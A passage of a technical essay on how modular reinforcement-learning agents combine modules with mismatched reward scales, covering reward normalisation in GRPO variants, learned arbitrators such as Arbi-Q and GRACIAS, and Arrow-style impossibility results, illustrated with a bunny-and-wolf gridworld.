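But much of this problem came from a faulty reward. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for not writing Chinese, only 1.2% and 0.6% of the two methods' outputs were not in Chinese, and their win rates were 71.5% and 74.0%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO made the Japanese more readable without reducing accuracy.

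They also tried fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation at values estimated once from older translation data. This worked nearly as well as normalising within each group, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than per-group normalisation. They still prefer the per-group version because fixed statistics may not suit new material. For Llama's Japanese translations, for example, the standard deviation of readability was 0.16 for speech and 0.23 for social media.

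Equal influence can also stop learning when rewards conflict. In another test, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers of a set length. Training Llama with MO-GRPO raised the first score only from 5.26 to 5.28 and left the second at 0.42. GRPO raised the first to 5.56 and lowered the second to 0.37. Ichihara and colleagues call staying near the starting point optimal here, but that follows only if the two rewards deserve equal weight.

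*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, also normalises each reward before adding them together. The paper's main criticism of GRPO is that it loses detail. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second response earns both rewards. Normalising each reward first gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so the better response is reinforced more strongly. A final step rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps them from growing with the number of rewards.

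This restores the number of rewards that a response earned, but not the size of the difference within one reward. In the paper's experiment on teaching a model to use software tools, the correctness score ran from −3 to 3. Two responses that score 2.9 and 3 get the same pair of correctness advantages as two that score −3 and 3. This is the same problem as in the example of the far-away wolf, and the last step can't fix it because the sizes of the gaps have already been lost.

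Even so, the method did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' tests. Over five training runs on the tool task, it reached higher scores for both correctness and format. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was up to 6.3% higher with one model and 2.3% higher with another, and more responses stayed short. Other groups soon adopted the method. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to design molecules that meet several criteria, *Decomposer* (2026) to turn written music into programs, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) to train a model that searches for information.

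Normalising did not give the designers full control over priorities. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. They therefore count the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold, and otherwise replace it with 0. Like a disagreement value, the threshold and the 0 must change with the rewards' units, or the rule stops being scale-invariant.

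### Equal spread as an exchange rate

All these rules still compare modules. Equating FindFood's average gap with AvoidWolf's needs as much justification as equating their largest gaps did in Section 3. Amartya Sen made this objection to range normalisation across people in 1970, pointing out that other scales are just as symmetrical. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later asked why one should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum.

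Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the choice isn't arbitrary if the aim is "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They reject range normalisation with an example in which Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Giving both theories the same range makes one lie as bad under the first theory as that outcome is under the second, so she may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

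Modules with only two levels of value have the same advantage. Suppose one module values five actions at 1 and five at 0, while another values one action at 1, one at 0 and eight at 0.5. Range normalisation weights them equally because both have a range of 1. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.22, so variance normalisation gives the second module 2.2 times the weight of the first.

Their first argument for variance starts from the premise that a theory has no influence if it values all options equally. They measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that does this, treating the values of the options as coordinates. AvoidWolf's values for the two actions give the point (−0.4, 0.95). The nearest point with equal coordinates is (0.275, 0.275), at a distance of 0.95. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal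 influence requires equal variance. The argument relies on straight-line distance. Measuring distance by the largest difference in any one coordinate leads to range normalisation instead.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Theories have equal say if a very small increase in the agent's confidence in any one of them improves its decisions, as that theory values them, by the same expected amount. Under certain assumptions about which theories and decisions are likely, only variance normalisation achieves this. If voting power is instead only the chance of changing a decision, and not how much the change matters, equal say requires equalising the average difference in value between two options.

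Normalizing by variance is the only method that both arguments support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is the best of its kind. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked with them on the problem, reaches a less confident conclusion: in a certain sense, the search for a principled method failed. Even if the arguments succeed, they show only how to give theories equal say, without establishing that theories deserve it. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare.

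The result also depends on which states and actions the arbitrator counts. Suppose the bunny's world gains a third state, as common as the other two, in which AvoidWolf's gap is 5 and FindFood's is still 0.18. AvoidWolf's average gap rises to 2.12, so its normalised gap beside the wolf drops from 1.97 to 0.64. The bunny now walks into the wolf, although nothing about that state has changed. Similarly, in one of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, adding an option that neither theory would ever choose changes the decision between the other two.

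Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend fixing the probabilities of all options in advance, using what the agent believed before it had any evidence. This prevents the exchange rate from drifting as the agent learns, and would avoid the endless switching in Ecoffet and Lehman's example. But a designer still has to choose those probabilities, and has no obvious reason to let them determine how many meals an encounter with the wolf is worth.

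Equal influence is also harder to defend for modules than for moral theories. Someone torn between two theories may not want to favour either, but a designer usually wants some modules to count for more. Suppose the bunny also has a TidyFur module that, like FindFood, favours going right, and whose gap is the same in every state. Its normalised gap is 1, however trivial its purpose. When the bunny is beside the wolf, the normalised gaps of FindFood and TidyFur add up to 2, which exceeds AvoidWolf's 1.97, so the bunny goes right.

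Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this problem with equal weights, and suggest multiplying each normalised reward by a weight that reflects its priority or reliability. Giving TidyFur a weight of 0.1 would save the bunny, since the total for going right would fall to 1.1. But to choose that weight, the designer has to judge how much tidy fur matters compared with being eaten, and normalisation was meant to avoid that comparison.

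## The view that the arbitrator needs a reward of its own

A designer who has to weigh a meal against an encounter with the wolf can express that judgment once, in a reward for the whole agent, and leave the modules' own rewards unchanged. The arbitrator then learns from this separate reward how to use the modules. Arbi-Q, one such system, doesn't use the modules' Q-values, so their units can't affect it. GRACIAS, another, does use them, and learns weights that compensate for mismatched units.

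### Arbitration as scheduling

The idea goes back to 2006, when Bhat and colleagues proposed treating arbitration as scheduling. An operating system's scheduler chooses which program runs next without comparing the numbers that the programs are calculating. In the same way, an arbitrator can choose which module controls the agent next without comparing Q-values. The programmer then has to state the trade-offs between the modules' goals explicitly, which Bhat and colleagues presented as a notable feature of their proposal. They also designed a programming language, A2BL, around these ideas, but the "benevolent dictator" that was to choose between the modules still had no algorithm.

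### How Arbi-Q works

Simpkins and Isbell made the dictator a reinforcement learner. Its actions are the modules, so the bunny's arbitrator has two: let FindFood choose, or let AvoidWolf choose. Its reward, called LiveLongProsper, is the score from Section 3: 0 for the wolf, 1.0 for food and 0.5 otherwise. This reward need not equal the sum of the modules' rewards, or have any relation to them. Each time step goes as follows:

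1. The arbitrator looks up the current state in its own Q-table and picks the module with the largest value, or occasionally a random module.
2. The chosen module looks up its own, smaller description of the state and picks its best action, or occasionally a random one.
3. The bunny takes that action.
4. The arbitrator uses its own reward to update the value of picking that module in that state.
5. Every module, chosen or not, uses its own reward to update the value of the action that the bunny took.

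(The longer pseudocode in the dissertation files the arbitrator's update under the bunny's action instead of the module. This must be a slip, because the arbitrator's actions are modules, and the 2019 version has it right.)

Simpkins works through the row of bunny, wolf and food in which summing failed. If the arbitrator picks FindFood, the bunny gets 0.5 now but meets the wolf next, so the choice is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. If it picks AvoidWolf, the bunny gets 0.5 now and is safe on the next step too, so the choice is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The arbitrator therefore picks AvoidWolf, and the bunny goes left. Multiplying FindFood's rewards by ten sent the bunny into the wolf under summing, but here it changes neither value.

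The arbitrator's reward now sets the trade-off between meals and wolves in one place. In LiveLongProsper, a meal adds 0.5 to the reward for an ordinary step and the wolf subtracts 0.5. A designer who thinks an encounter is as bad as 20 missed meals can change the wolf's reward from 0 to −9.5 without changing FindFood or AvoidWolf. The new reward doesn't bring back the problem of units, since only one learner uses it. Multiplying all three rewards by ten leaves the best choice of module unchanged.

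### Invariance by construction

Each module contributes only its best action to the agent's choice. A positive affine transformation of a module's Q-values doesn't change its best action, so it doesn't affect the arbitrator. This is how Simpkins and Isbell get scale invariance, regardless of what the arbitrator has learned. They also present the arbitrator as a way to avoid the impossibility theorem.

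The invariance also holds during learning. The arbitrator's own reward is the same in both runs from Section 2, the one with the original module rewards and the one with transformed rewards and matching initial Q-values. As long as the modules propose the same actions, the arbitrator has the same experiences and makes the same updates, so it picks the same module on the next step. The earlier provisos about initial values and neural networks still apply to the modules.

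Arbi-Q also avoids the problem that Section 2 described for invariant arbitrators that receive only the current Q-values. It has a separate table entry for each state, so it can learn to pick AvoidWolf when the wolf is next to the bunny and FindFood when the wolf is across the grid. The arbitrator's reward restores the information about the size of the danger that rescaling removed from AvoidWolf's values.

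Replacing a module is different from rescaling it, though. If a stranger's new AvoidWolf recommends different actions, the arbitrator has to learn again, because its entries describe the old module. Composability in Simpkins and Isbell's sense means that nobody has to edit the modules, but the arbitrator may still need more training.

### The bunny experiment

Simpkins and Isbell trained Arbi-Q under the same conditions as the summing bunny from Section 3, with AvoidWolf's rewards first at their original size and then multiplied by ten. The probability of a random choice fell steadily from 0.4. They paused after every hundredth of the training run to score the bunny, which followed its current policy, without random choices, for 1,000 episodes. The task has no natural end, and they don't say how long an episode lasts. Arbi-Q showed no loss from the mismatch in reward size that had hurt the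 summing bunny, and it reached scores similar to those of summing with the original rewards. The paper gives these results as learning curves, with no table of scores.

Arbi-Q is designed to be unaffected by the factor of ten, so the experiment mostly confirms that the program works as intended. The comparison between the two methods is unfair because the arbitrator's reward is the score itself. Arbi-Q was therefore trained in both runs on the same measure used to evaluate it. As Section 3 showed, the summing bunny was in effect trained on that measure only with the original rewards. A fairer comparison would have used a summing agent that could recalibrate its weights using the same score.

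Simpkins and Isbell also found that Arbi-Q learned equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning. Q-learning produces exaggerated values, but Arbi-Q doesn't add the modules' values together, so the exaggeration doesn't matter unless it changes which action a module values most.

When the delivery robot from Section 4 chooses between the small job and driving to the junction, both of its Q-learning modules recommend driving. The small job is better, but the arbitrator can't choose it because no module recommends it, and no arbitrator reward can fix this. With Sarsa, if the robot would serve Ann at the junction, Bob's module recommends the small job, so the arbitrator can choose it. So the robustness that Simpkins and Isbell observed in the bunny's world doesn't hold for every task.

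### When the best action is nobody's favourite

The first limitation of Arbi-Q that Simpkins and Isbell list is that the agent's action always comes from one of the modules, and the best action may not be any module's choice. The best action can be missed even when every Q-value is correct. In the example from Section 4, a middle action is worth 0.9 to both modules, but each module's highest-valued action is a different one, worth 1.

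Gupta and colleagues built GRACIAS in 2021 to recover such compromises. The name stands for Global Reward Aware Composition of Individual Action Utilities. Instead of picking a module, the arbitrator looks at the state and gives each module a weight between 0 and 1. The agent then takes the action with the largest value of

w₁(s)Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s)Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙ(s)Qₙ(s, a)

and the arbitrator receives the global reward for the result. In the example, the middle action wins whenever neither weight is more than nine times the other. Setting all the weights to 1 gives summed-Q arbitration, and setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives Arbi-Q's rule, so both are special cases.

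The arbitrator's weights can take any value in a continuous range, so a table can't list all its options. Gupta and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient, a method with two neural networks. One outputs the weights, and the other, the critic, estimates how much future global reward those weights will bring. The program adjusts the first network to raise the critic's estimate. The modules are also neural networks and learn by a form of Q-learning. Gupta and colleagues chose it over Sarsa partly because it can reuse stored experience, and they expected the arbitrator's weights to make up for exaggerated values.

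There are some actions the agent will never take, whatever the weights. In the delivery robot's case, both modules prefer driving to the small job, so driving has a larger weighted sum for any weights that aren't both zero. Some compromises are also impossible. If the middle action in the other example were worth 0.4 to each module instead of 0.9, one of the extreme actions would always have a larger weighted sum, so the agent would never take the middle action, even if the global reward favoured it.

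### Robustness by relearning

GRACIAS is not scale-invariant. Its weights depend on the state and multiply the raw Q-values, so a trained arbitrator can't adjust to a change in a module's units without more training. In the bunny's state, FindFood gives 0.8 to right and 0.62 to left, and AvoidWolf gives −0.4 and 0.95. With weights of 0.5 each, left wins by 0.785 to 0.2. If FindFood's values are multiplied by ten after training, right wins by 3.8 to 3.575 and the bunny walks into the wolf. More training could lower FindFood's weight to 0.3, and left would win again, by 2.335 to 2.2. Until then, the agent behaves as badly as one that sums the Q-values.

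The amount of relearning depends on the size of the mismatch. The bunny goes left only if the ratio of FindFood's weight to AvoidWolf's stays below a limit, and that limit falls as FindFood's scale rises. The last column gives the share of weight pairs that would meet the limit if the arbitrator drew both weights uniformly at random:

| FindFood's values | Limit on the ratio of weights | Random pairs that save the bunny |
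|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5 | 93% |
| × 10 | 0.75 | 38% |
| × 1,000 | 0.0075 | 0.4% |

Suitable weights exist at every scale, but an arbitrator that explores by trying different weights finds them less often as the mismatch in scale grows. Dividing each module's Q-values by that module's largest gap before applying the weights would remove this problem and make GRACIAS invariant too. It would also give the normalising rules of Section 5 a way to choose weights, which they lacked.

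The arbitrator and the modules change at the same time, which makes it harder to show that learning settles. As the modules' Q-values change, the same weights lead to different actions and so to different rewards. Gupta and colleagues show that the process converges if the arbitrator's learning rate shrinks faster than the modules' rates, so that the modules have nearly settled by the time the arbitrator makes each change. The proof applies to modules that store their values in tables, and it guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve. Simpkins and Isbell say that Arbi-Q inherits Sarsa's convergence properties, but those assume a fixed problem, and the consequences of picking FindFood keep changing until it has finished learning.

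### Tests on Bunny World, Racetrack and Qbert

Gupta and colleagues compared GRACIAS with Arbi-Q, summing, and a single deep Q-network trained on the global reward. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and plotted the average reward per episode. In the main test, they chose rewards that would be hard for summing, and it converged to poor policies in all three domains. In Bunny World, the food module's rewards were much larger than the predator module's, so the bunny ignored the predator and soon died. GRACIAS learned good policies and learned them fastest. The single network eventually did about as well.

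In a repeat of the test with rewards that suited summing, GRACIAS did about as well as summing in Bunny World and Racetrack, though it started slightly more slowly because it had to find its weights. It also learned a good policy in Qbert, where summing failed even with these rewards. The Qbert result is better evidence for a global reward than the main test, because nobody had picked the reward scales to make summing look bad.

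A further test on Bunny World compared the three modular methods at five sets of reward scales. Summing was unstable and did worse on many of them. GRACIAS did well on all five. Arbi-Q's results barely depended on the scales, but it was consistently slow and never reached a good policy. Every agent was trained from scratch at each set of scales, so the test shows that GRACIAS can learn with modules whose reward scales don't match, but not what happens when a module is rescaled after the arbitrator has finished training.

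Gupta and colleagues blame Arbi-Q's poor scores on its all-or-nothing control. In their Bunny World, the predator follows the bunny almost constantly, so giving the food module control can be fatal in nearly any state. Giving the predator module control wastes chances to eat. Suppose three of the four moves are safe, so that the predator module values them equally, and one of those three leads to food. If the module breaks the tie at random, the bunny moves toward the food only a third of the time, whereas it would do so every time if it followed a weighted sum of the two modules' values.

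This conflicts with the earlier finding that Arbi-Q performs about as well as summing. Differences between the two worlds may explain this. In Bunny-Wolf world, an encounter lowers the bunny's reward only as much as a missed meal does, and the bunny then carries on from another cell, so handing control to the wrong module does little harm. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the original learning curves have different horizontal scales, and that Arbi-Q took orders of magnitude longer than summing. Simpkins and Isbell don't discuss why it was slower. One likely cause is that Arbi-Q explores twice, once when it picks a module and again when the module picks an action. If both choices start with a 0.4 chance of being random, only 36% of early steps involve no random choice.

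In the test closest to the original purpose of reusing modules, every modular method started with one module already trained. GRACIAS learned faster than it had from scratch, while mismatched scales again hurt summing and Arbi-Q again ended with lower performance. A single network cannot use a ready-made module.

### Later designs

Newer systems whose modules don't output Q-values also rely on a global reward. In *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning*, each module outputs a probability for every action, and the hard or soft selector from Section 1 learns from the global reward. Soft selection, which averages the modules' probabilities, usually did better than running one module at a time. On a task where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door on an 8 by 8 grid, soft selection's average reward over ten runs was 0.94, against 0.02 for hard selection. On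 an empty grid, both scored 0.93. Adding five modules that acted at random left soft selection at 0.90 on a task with lava to avoid, but cut hard selection from 0.86 to 0.01.

These results agree with the complaint about Arbi-Q, but the hard selector here picks a module at random using learned probabilities, and its performance depends on a temperature setting, according to the paper. So some of the gap may come from that randomness rather than from a lack of compromises.

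Although probabilities have no units, the scale of the rewards can still affect them through the way a module calculates them. One of the paper's modules searches a database of past runs and turns the rewards it finds into probabilities with an exponential formula. If two actions score 0.2 and 0.1, they get probabilities of 52% and 48%. Multiplying the stored rewards by ten changes these to 73% and 27%. The selector would then have to relearn its weights, as in GRACIAS.

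The same paper addresses cases where no module recommends the best action. It adds a module that learns directly from the global reward and can propose any action. In the delivery robot's case, this module could learn to recommend the small job. The designer can also let a trusted rule veto actions, such as stepping onto lava. A veto specifies a trade-off without a conversion rate between the modules' rewards, because no amount of reward elsewhere can override it.

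*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the learned arbitrator but gives up independent modules. Four controllers (stabilize, avoid, approach and explore) each propose a movement and a priority. The arbitrator turns the priorities into weights and averages the movements. Multiplying one controller's priorities by ten would change the weights, but all four controllers learn together from one overall training objective, so the arbitrator never has to combine priorities learned separately in different units. Averaging can still fail if one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, because the average goes straight ahead. The training objective pushes the arbitrator to rely on few controllers at a time, which should make this rarer.

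### What the global reward costs

Simpkins calls writing the arbitrator's reward a "small cost", but he and Isbell both admit that it isn't obvious how to do it. They advise asking why the agent pursues each module's goal (the bunny eats food and avoids the wolf to live longer), or imagining the score in a video game.

Their own example shows how easily this goes wrong. Suppose a bunny can eat now and meet the wolf on the next step, or spend two quiet steps without eating. LiveLongProsper gives 1.0 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.0 for the first option and 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 for the second. If everything afterwards is equal, the arbitrator should let the bunny be eaten, even though the reward is meant to help it live long. At least a designer can see the mistake in three numbers and change them.

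The harder objection is that a designer who has a global reward may not need modules. A single learner could train on that reward, and there would be no module scales to compare. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the single network eventually matched GRACIAS. The advantages of modules were faster learning and the chance to reuse them once trained. Some of that speed came from the modules' rewards. In Qbert, every module received the same full screen as the single network, so it had no smaller problem to solve, but its reward indicated more directly which actions had helped with its task.

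The arbitrator can also bring back the curse of dimensionality that modules were meant to avoid. It may have to track the bunny, the food and the wolf together to judge when a meal is worth the risk. Its table would then have 15,625 states and two modules to choose from, or 31,250 entries, half as many as a single learner with four actions. Adding a mate and a third module raises this to 1,171,875 entries, three quarters of the single learner's 1,562,500. With four modules and four actions, the two tables are the same size. Simpkins and Isbell accept that Arbi-Q may be poorly suited to such problems unless the designer finds a smaller state description for the arbitrator.

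## Whether scale invariance reduces Q-values to rankings

A scale-invariant arbitrator has to treat Q-values as rankings only if it also satisfies pairwise independence, which means that its ranking of two actions depends only on the modules' values for those two. An arbitrator without this property can be scale-invariant and still use the sizes of the gaps between Q-values. Arbi-Q ignores the gaps because it takes only each module's best action. Simpkins and Isbell also defend this design with a theorem about rankings, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that scale invariance alone rules out using the gaps.

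### Why only the order of a pair survives

A positive affine transformation can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. To turn u and v into u′ and v′, take

a = (u′ − v′)/(u − v) and b = u′ − au

The two differences have the same sign, so a is positive. Then au + b = u′ by the choice of b, and av + b = u′ − a(u − v) = v′. For example, AvoidWolf's values for right and left are −0.4 and 0.95 when the wolf is near, and 0.94 and 0.95 when it is far away. Multiplying the first pair by 0.0074 and adding 0.943 gives the second pair.

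Blackorby and Bossert (2004) use this fact in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, a survey of how to rank social outcomes by people's utilities. The same argument works for modules. If every module puts x and y in the same order in two sets of Q-values, old and new, then each module has an a and b that turn its old values for x and y into its new ones. (If a module values x and y equally, adding a constant is enough.) By scale invariance, applying each module's a and b to all its old values doesn't change the arbitrator's ranking. The transformed values match the new ones for x and y, though perhaps not for other actions, and pairwise independence means the other actions make no difference. The arbitrator therefore ranks x and y the same way under the old and new values, so its ranking of the pair depends only on how each module orders them.

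The argument needs pairwise independence because it works on only two values at a time. No affine transformation turns 1, 0.9 and 0 into 1, 0.1 and 0, as Section 2 showed, so an arbitrator that uses all three values can distinguish modules with these values. It can't if it must compare the top two actions by themselves, because 1 and 0.9 are then equivalent to 1 and 0.1.

### An invariant rule that uses gaps, and its price

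Range normalisation, which rescales each module's values to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them across modules, is a counterexample to the general claim that scale invariance reduces Q-values to rankings. In Section 5, multiplying a module's values by a constant did not change which action the method chose. However, whether it chose the compromise action depended on the gaps between the values, even though the rankings stayed the same.

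The price is that an action the arbitrator never selects can decide between two others. Suppose module 1 values x and y at 1 and 0, and module 2 values them at 0 and 1. With only these two actions, the normalised totals are equal. Now add a third action, z:

| Value of z | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to module 1, 0 to module 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0 | y |
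| 0 to module 1, −1 to module 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | x |

Neither module has changed its values for x and y. In general, if z is worth −t to module 1 and −s to module 2, for nonnegative t and s, the totals are 1 + s/(1 + s) for x and 1 + t/(1 + t) for y. The arbitrator selects y if t is larger and x if s is larger, so the choice between x and y goes against the module that assigns z the lower value.

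This could kill the bunny. Section 5 showed that right and left tie when the wolf is near. Suppose the bunny gets a third move that is worth 0.62 to FindFood, the same as going left, and −1.75 to AvoidWolf, which makes it far more dangerous than going right. This raises going right from the bottom of AvoidWolf's scale to halfway up. The totals are now 1.5 for right and 1 for left, so adding a more dangerous move makes the bunny walk into the wolf.

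Rules that use only rankings can have the same fault. Under the Borda count, each of four candidates gets four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) has an example with three voters. One ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, A wins by 10 to 9, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. An arbitrator that applied the Borda count to modules' rankings would be scale-invariant and ordinal, but it would not satisfy pairwise independence.

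### The impossibility result

Simpkins and Isbell state that no arbitration function satisfies all five conditions from Section 3 if there are at least three actions, citing a 1980 paper by Roberts. They call the conditions universality, unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives (their name for pairwise independence), scale invariance and non-dictatorship ("no module gets its way all the time"). They then describe agents with "more than three actions" as too complex for ideal arbitration, but the impossibility result already holds for three.

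The result goes back to Arrow's theorem, which concerns procedures for turning several people's rankings into one. Arrow required a procedure to accept any combination of rankings, produce a ranking without cycles, respect unanimous preferences, satisfy pairwise independence and have no dictator. He proved that no procedure meets all these conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Majority voting on each pair fails because it can produce cycles, like the choices among three moral theories in Section 5.

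Two modules and three actions are enough to show why the impossibility holds. Suppose module 1 prefers x to y, module 2 prefers y to x, and the arbitrator ranks x above y. By pairwise independence, it does so wherever the modules rank z. Now let module 1's full ranking be x, y, z and module 2's be y, z, x. The arbitrator still ranks x above y. It also ranks y above z, because both modules do, and therefore x above z. Only module 1 prefers x to z, so by pairwise independence it wins every conflict in which it favours x over z. Similar arguments extend this to every other pair, in both directions, so a module that wins one conflict wins every conflict. Treating x and y as equal doesn't avoid this result, because the same two rankings would still put x above z, and module 1 would then win the other pairs too, including x against y. Arrow's theorem covers any finite number of modules.

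Sen extended the theorem to numerical utilities in 1970. He found that knowing how strongly each person prefers one alternative to another doesn't avoid the impossibility if nobody can compare those strengths between people. The same holds for modules because, by the affine argument above, scale invariance and pairwise independence together leave the arbitrator with only each module's ordering of each pair, as in Arrow's setting.

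Blackorby and Bossert first show that a ranking of alternatives can depend only on the list of utilities that each alternative gives to people, provided that the ranking satisfies pairwise independence, the domain includes all possible utilities, and alternatives that give everyone the same utility are ranked as indifferent. Hammond's *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (1996) credits this step to 1977 work by d'Aspremont and Gevers and by Sen, and makes a minor correction to Roberts's version. Blackorby and Bossert then apply the affine argument to the lists. If the ranking must also respect unanimity and be continuous, so that small changes in utility don't cause abrupt changes in the ranking, the only possible rules follow one person's utility alone.

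They conclude that a reasonable rule has to compare people's utilities, which for an arbitrator means giving up scale invariance. Comparing utilities doesn't always require an exchange rate. If only levels are comparable, the continuous rules that respect unanimity and treat everyone alike rank each alternative by the utility in one fixed position, such as the lowest. The cautious arbitrator from Section 2 is an example.

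Grades allow another kind of comparison. Three modules could label every action "fatal", "harmful", "harmless" or "useful", and the arbitrator could select the action with the best median label. An action's median label doesn't depend on the other actions, so this rule satisfies pairwise independence as applied to grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading also meets Arrow's other conditions when the number of voters is odd. But the grades must mean the same thing for every module. If the modules' thresholds may differ, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Someone would have to decide where AvoidWolf's "harmful" begins, and move that threshold whenever the module's reward units changed.

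### Weaker forms of independence

Pairwise independence removes the gaps, so an obvious remedy is to weaken it. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that cardinal preferences would run into the same impossibility as rankings, and Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler published a proof of a version of his conjecture in 1977. Hylland commented on the problem in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980).

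One natural way to weaken the condition makes no difference once there are four actions. Suppose the arbitrator's ranking of any three actions may depend on all the modules' values for those three, including the gaps, but on nothing else. With exactly three actions, this rules out nothing, so range normalisation is allowed. With a fourth action, w, the ranking of x, y and z can't depend on the values of w, and the ranking of w, x and y can't depend on the values of z. How x compares with y therefore depends only on the values of x and y, which is full pairwise independence. The bunny has four moves, so the weaker condition gives its arbitrator no extra freedom.

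The economist Marc Fleurbaey, who wanted to take fairness into account, recommends a different condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak independence. Under this condition, the ranking of two options may depend on people's preferences between them and also on which other options each person considers exactly as good as either one. Whether Ann envies Bob's basket of fruit, for example, depends on how she ranks the current distribution against one in which they swap baskets. Pairwise independence prevents a rule from using that information when it compares the current distribution with a third.

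Weak independence adds little for an arbitrator with four moves, because exact ties between Q-values are rare. It adds much more if the arbitrator may choose at random, since gambles between actions then count as options. In the first row of the table above, module 1 values y as much as an even chance of x or z, while in the second row it values y as much as z. Weak independence allows the arbitrator to react to this difference.

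Weak independence also allows range normalisation, because an action's normalised value is the probability p at which taking the best action with probability p, and the worst otherwise, has the same value for the module as the action itself (Section 2). A rule that adds up these probabilities satisfies weak independence and still uses the gaps between Q-values. But a third action z can still determine whether x or y ranks higher, so weak independence permits the behaviour that pairwise independence was meant to prevent.

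### Selecting one action instead of ranking them all

Arrow's theorem is about complete rankings, but an arbitrator only has to select one action. If the bunny always has the same four moves, its behavior doesn't depend on how the arbitrator would have ranked the three rejected ones.

Arrow's own independence condition requires the choice from a set of alternatives to stay the same if everyone's preferences among those alternatives stay the same. With Q-values in place of rankings, and a set that always contains every action, this means only that the same Q-values must lead to the same choice, which is true of any arbitrator that doesn't choose at random. Range normalisation with a fixed order for breaking ties then has all five of the properties that Simpkins and Isbell want. The impossibility therefore doesn't carry over to an arbitrator that always selects from the same set of actions.

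It returns in part when the set of available moves varies, as when a bunny in the corner of the grid can't go north. If an arbitrator normalises over only the available moves, unavailable moves don't affect its choice, as Arrow's condition requires, but no single ranking explains its choices from different sets. In the first row of the table, x and y tie when they are the only options, but the arbitrator chooses y when z is also available. Section 5 described cyclic choices that arise in the same way.

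The arbitrator could instead normalise over all moves, including impossible ones. This gives a consistent ranking, but a module's value for an impossible move may then determine which of two possible moves the bunny makes. That value may also be meaningless, since a module never updates its random initial value for a move the bunny can't make in that state.

Accepting some inconsistency doesn't help much if the arbitrator must still satisfy pairwise independence. Allan Gibbard studied rules whose strict preferences must be transitive but whose ties need not be. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, there is a group of people such that the rule strictly prefers one alternative to another whenever they all do, and never does so if any of them strictly prefers the other. If FindFood and AvoidWolf form that group, the arbitrator has a preference only when they agree, and it still needs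 a way to choose when they don't.

### Misreporting is a separate problem

Simpkins and Isbell define independence as the requirement that a module's preference between two actions not depend on whether a third is available. Read literally, this restricts the modules, not the arbitrator. It may also be unreasonable, because Q-values include future rewards. If the bunny could no longer dig, AvoidWolf's Q-value for taking a path it could leave only by digging would be lower.

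They add that independence prevents a module from influencing the choice by "dishonestly reporting its own preference ordering". Resistance to misreporting is a different property from independence, and it is the subject of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s. By that theorem, if a rule selects one winner from people's rankings and at least three alternatives can win, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one person always gets their way.

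The two properties are related. In the Borda example, the voter who moved B to last place may have been lying to help A, and the lie works because the Borda count isn't pairwise independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem systematically connect such manipulation with violations of independence, though strategic voting played no part in Arrow's presentation of his theorem. Under independence, a false report about z can't affect how x compares with y, but a false report about x and y still can.

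An ordinary module such as FindFood isn't trained to misreport its Q-values. Its updates move them towards the returns it observes and don't reward it for changing the arbitrator's choice. Manipulation is a real danger with modules that learn what to report, such as the moral theories in Section 5 that put all their votes on a favourite action. A programmer who wanted a module to win more often could also exaggerate its values on purpose. Under range normalisation, they would do this by giving the module's favourite action a value of 1 and all the others 0. A designer who combines modules from untrusted sources therefore has reason to worry about manipulation, but pairwise independence alone won't prevent it.

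### A different winner in each state

A dictator in Arrow's sense is someone whose strict preferences prevail regardless of what everyone else prefers. In each state, the module that a trained Arbi-Q agent's arbitrator has learned to pick is a dictator in this sense.

Over the bunny's whole life, neither module's preferred action is always chosen, so Arbi-Q meets the non-dictatorship condition as Simpkins and Isbell word it. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem. In the proof above, a module that wins one conflict in a state also wins the others there, because the arbitrator ranks all the actions in a single consistent order. If the arbitrator may use a different function in each state, different states can have different dictators. An arbitrator that receives only the current Q-values has to use the same function everywhere, so the same module would be dictator in every state.

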